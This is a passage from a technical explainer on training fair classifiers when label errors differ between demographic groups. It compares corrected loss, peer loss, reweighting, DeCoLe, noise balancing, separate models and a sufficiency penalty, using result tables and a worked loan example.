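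Wang and colleagues tested both losses under an equalised-odds constraint. They flipped labels in the training data at different rates for women and men, and measured the gaps on unflipped test labels.

| Training | Adult, largest gap | Adult, accuracy | German credit, largest gap | German credit, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.4 points | 76.1% | 2.7 points | 70.5% |
| Corrected loss, true rates | 1.5 | 81.2% | 11.8 | 68.5% |
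| Corrected loss, estimated rates | 1.4 | 76.0% | 11.1 | 71.5% |
| Peer loss, true rates | 1.2 | 77.0% | 0.0 | 70.0% |
| Peer loss, estimated rates | 1.7 | 75.1% | 1.6 | 70.5% |

With the true noise rates, the corrected loss clearly helped on Adult but failed on the German data, which contain only 1,000 people. The men's flip rates there were 55% and 35%, so the corrected loss for a recorded positive was 6.5ℓ(yes) − 5.5ℓ(no), and random variation probably outweighed the signal.

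Some of the classifiers trained with peer loss may have small gaps mainly because they hardly distinguish between people. In the German data, 70% of people are good credit risks, so a classifier that approved everybody would be 70% accurate and have no gap. On Adult, predicting "low" for everyone is right 76% of the time. The fairness constraints in these tests also rely on the mistaken lemma discussed in the previous section, so a developer should replace them with the correct formulas.

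Noise correction does harm when the labels don't need it. When Wang and colleagues ran the method on Adult without adding noise, estimating the noise rates as before, the corrected loss lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Peer loss gave an accuracy of 81.2% and a gap of 3.8 points.

### Reweighting the records

In 2020, Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum proposed a method that doesn't use noise rates. It assumes that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, such as equal rates of positives in each group, and that the recorded labels differ from them as little as possible. The developer trains a classifier, measures how far it violates the criterion, gives more weight to records that would reduce the violation, and trains again.

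Weighting the training records can correct much of the error caused by unequal noise rates. If a group's records miss 20% of its positives, a person with a 50% chance of being positive has only a 40% chance of being recorded as positive. Counting each of the group's positive records 1.5 times brings this back to 50%, so decisions at a 50% cut-off are right for the whole group. Scores away from the cut-off remain slightly wrong, and a person with a true chance of 80% gets a score of 73%.

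In the loan example, giving the minority's positive records a weight slightly above three would be enough for the lender to accept all 125 qualified members and nobody unqualified. However, the right weight is hard to identify. At this weight the lender accepts 25% of the majority and 12.5% of the minority, so a lender seeking equal acceptance rates would keep raising it. Seeking equal true positive rates on the records would also lead to the wrong weight, since the perfect rule's rates on the records are 33% in the majority and 100% in the minority.

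Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, also object that the weights depend only on a person's group and recorded label, so the method never identifies which records are wrong. An organisation gets no benefit from the method when it uses the same data for other purposes.

### Searching for wrong labels group by group

Their own method, DeCoLe, applies confident learning to each group separately, with its own classifier and thresholds. In the loan example, if the lender ran confident learning on the joint logistic regression, the 125 qualified minority borrowers would score 0.25, below the average of 0.38 for recorded negatives, so the method would flag all 125 of their correct positive records as errors. It would also flag the majority's 900 missed positives, but narrowly fail to flag any of its 2,700 false positives.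 When run separately on each group, it flags exactly the 3,600 wrong records, all of them in the majority.

Li and colleagues (2023) report the same failure in a simulation with 10,000 points, 30% of them in a minority. The labels missed 40% of the minority's positives and 5% of the majority's, and wrongly marked 5% of the minority's negatives and 20% of the majority's as positive. The best straight boundaries for the two groups were almost at right angles. Deleting the records flagged by ordinary confident learning left the minority with a higher share of missed positives than deleting records at random did. DeCoLe did much better in both groups, as expected in a simulation that gave each group its own pattern.

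The test on real data used posts about young adults and about older people. The recorded label was the answer to a single question, whether the post was hate speech, and the reference label came from the eight-part ratings. DeCoLe found significantly more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, with similar precision, and left fewer missed cases of hate speech in both groups. In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues report an advantage over other detection methods on the same source of data. They explain that few datasets contain recorded labels, better labels and group membership together, so evidence from lending or medicine is still lacking.

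A theorem guarantees that DeCoLe finds every error if fewer than half of each group's positives and fewer than half of its negatives are wrong, and if each classifier's predictions reflect the noise rates closely enough. The simplest version assumes that everyone in a group with the same true label has the same predicted chance of a positive record. This excludes outcomes that are hard to predict, so an unexpected but correctly recorded default would look like an error.

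The 2023 version deletes the flagged records, while the 2025 version has people check them. Checking is safer for a small group, where deleting a few correct but unusual positives could remove much of what a classifier can learn. It also shows how many of the flags were justified.

### Adding noise to the cleaner group

Liu and Wang instead add noise to the more accurate labels. As shown earlier, the lender in the loan example makes no mistakes once both groups' labels are equally noisy.

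The developer has to know which group has less label noise, but not the size of the difference. Liu and Wang identify that group by comparing each person's record with those of the two people whose features are most similar, using these neighbours as a substitute for repeated labels. If all three have the same true label and the noise rate is e, their records agree with probability (1 − e)³ + e³. This is 52% at 20% noise and 28% at 40%, so the group with less agreement is the noisier one. The method then flips labels at random in the other group, adjusting the flip rate until agreement is equal in both. The assumption of a shared true label fails where similar people have different outcomes, so a group that is merely hard to predict will look noisy.

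This correction loses information. At a flip rate of 0.4, only 75 of the 125 qualified minority borrowers keep their positive record and 350 of the 875 unqualified ones gain one, so the difference in recorded rates shrinks from 100 percentage points to 20. By the formula for random classification noise in the first section, up to 25 times as much data is needed. Among 20 qualified people with the same features, there is a 13% chance that fewer than half keep their positive record, and a model that treated them separately would then reject them all. A lower flip rate, such as the 26% that is enough here, loses less information.

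Liu and Wang make the trade-off explicit for noise that differs between positives and negatives. Their bound on the error of the corrected loss has one term for the complexity of the classifier and one for mistakes in the estimated rates, each divided by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the two noise rates. Balancing the rates removes the second term but increases the first. With rates of 20% and 40%, raising the lower rate to 40% doubles the first term. Balancing is worthwhile when the rates are close together and the estimates are poor.

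In their fairness experiments, they flipped 20% of labels in one group and 40% in the other, and required the classifier to satisfy equalised odds. The table shows the remaining gap on clean test labels, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | The same after balancing | Peer loss | The same after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.48 | 3.16 | 2.95 | 1.67 |
| COMPAS | 2.87 | 6.07 | 7.55 | 3.63 |
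| FairFace photographs | 5.87 | 1.38 | 4.70 | 0.25 |

Balancing narrowed the gap in five of the six comparisons. Liu and Wang attribute the exception to COMPAS having only ten features, which are rather uninformative. They also state that equal noise rates are enough for equalised odds on the recorded labels to carry over to the true labels. As with the similar theorem by Wang and colleagues, this holds only if base rates are equal too. Liu and Wang resample the data so that half of each group's recorded labels are positive, but this doesn't change the share of those positives that are false, so the condition still applies.

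### Separate models and the law

Training a separate model for each group does not require knowing the noise rates, and it protects a group with clean labels from errors in other groups' labels. It does not correct errors in a group's own labels, such as missed heart attacks in women.

The other limit is the small amount of minority data. By a common rule of thumb, logistic regression needs at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per weight, so the 125 qualified minority borrowers would support about a dozen weights, while the majority's records would support hundreds. A compromise is to fit one model for everybody, with a few extra weights that let the most important features have different effects in the minority, and in the loan example one such weight is enough.

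Separate models and separate cut-offs use a person's group when making the decision, which the law often restricts. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs for different races or sexes in employment tests. Corrected losses, reweighting, label cleaning and noise balancing need group membership only during training, and the finished classifier can work without it. That is easier to defend legally, but a regulator might not accept it. A lender that doesn't know its customers' race can't use any of these methods for racial groups, because it can't estimate their noise rates.

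### A penalty for scores that mean different things

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for group sufficiency, which unequal noise generally destroys. It adds a penalty to the training loss for the conditional mutual information between the true label and the group,

I(Y; G | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, G).

Here Y is the true label, G the group, S the score, and H the remaining uncertainty about the label. The difference measures how much a person's group reveals about their true label once the score is known, and it is zero if the score is sufficient. Two small auxiliary models estimate the two terms, one from the score alone and the other from the score and the group. Because the true labels are unknown, both estimates use each group's flip rates, as the corrected loss does. The finished classifier doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

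The experiments used eight datasets, four with added noise (including Adult) and four whose labels were already imperfect. In the main Adult experiment, 75% of one class's labels were flipped among women and none among men. The sufficiency gap is the average difference between a group's true rate and the overall rate at the same score. Ordinary training gave a gap of 0.029, the penalty reduced it to 0.016, and a model trained on clean labels had 0.013. The penalty removed most of the avoidable gap, and the AUC did not fall (0.899 without the penalty, 0.903 with it).

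This result depends on two advantages that a real developer may lack. The researchers supplied the true noise rates, and they chose model settings using validation data with clean labels. The next table shows results on Adult with and without these advantages. In the last four rows, the noise flipped women's labels in both directions.

| Noise in women's labels | Noise rates | Validation labels | Gap, ordinary training | Gap with penalty |
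|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of one class | Known | Clean | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 75% of one class | Estimated | Noisy | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| 60% of all | Known | Clean | 0.093 | 0.022 |
| 60% of all | Estimated | Clean | 0.093 | 0.061 |
| 80% of all | Known | Clean | 0.090 | 0.047 |
| 80% of all | Estimated | Clean | 0.090 | 0.101 |

With estimated rates, the gain shrinks, and at 80% noise it becomes a loss. Someone who knows that 80% of the labels are wrong can reverse them all, leaving 20% noise. Confident learning can't discover this, because the records look exactly like those of a group with 20% noise and the opposite true labels. Noise above 50% is unrealistic for most records, so this is a harsh test, but the benefit is also smaller with estimated rates when the noise is one-sided.

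On the four datasets with real label errors, the penalty made little difference. On three of them, ordinary training already gave a gap below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these errors depended on features the method ignores, and not much on the group. On the fourth, which covers pupils' exam results, the penalty reduced the gap from 0.050 to 0.047, a change far smaller than the variation between runs.

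A classifier can also have a small gap and still predict badly. On data about law students, a classifier with the penalty had the smallest gap of any method, 0.050, but its AUC was 0.26, which means it usually ranked students who would pass the bar exam below those who would fail. Anyone using the method should therefore check accuracy as well as the gap.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the developer knows about the errors.

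| What the developer knows | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's noise rates, from an audit | Corrected loss, or a cut-off for each group; Zhang and colleagues' penalty if scores must mean the same for everyone | High variance when a + b is close to 1 |
| That one group's labels are reliable, with plenty of records | A separate model for that group | Legal limits |
| Which group is cleaner, but not by how much | Noise balancing, on a copy of the data | Loss of information about the cleaner group |
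| That errors are missed positives at random and base rates are equal | An equal opportunity rule, or reweighting | Wrong decisions if base rates differ |
| Only a ceiling on the noise | Filtertron | No guarantee for a small group |
| Nothing, but there is money to check some records | DeCoLe, with people checking the flagged records | Correct but surprising labels look like errors |

In the last case, the developer should spend part of the money on checking a random sample from each group to estimate its noise rate. The records that DeCoLe flags aren't enough for this, because they are more likely to be wrong than others. The developer can also use the sample's corrected labels to test whether the chosen method helped. If the sample shows few errors, the best choice may be to train on the records as they are, since correcting the Adult dataset when nobody had added noise made the classifier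 less accurate and less fair.
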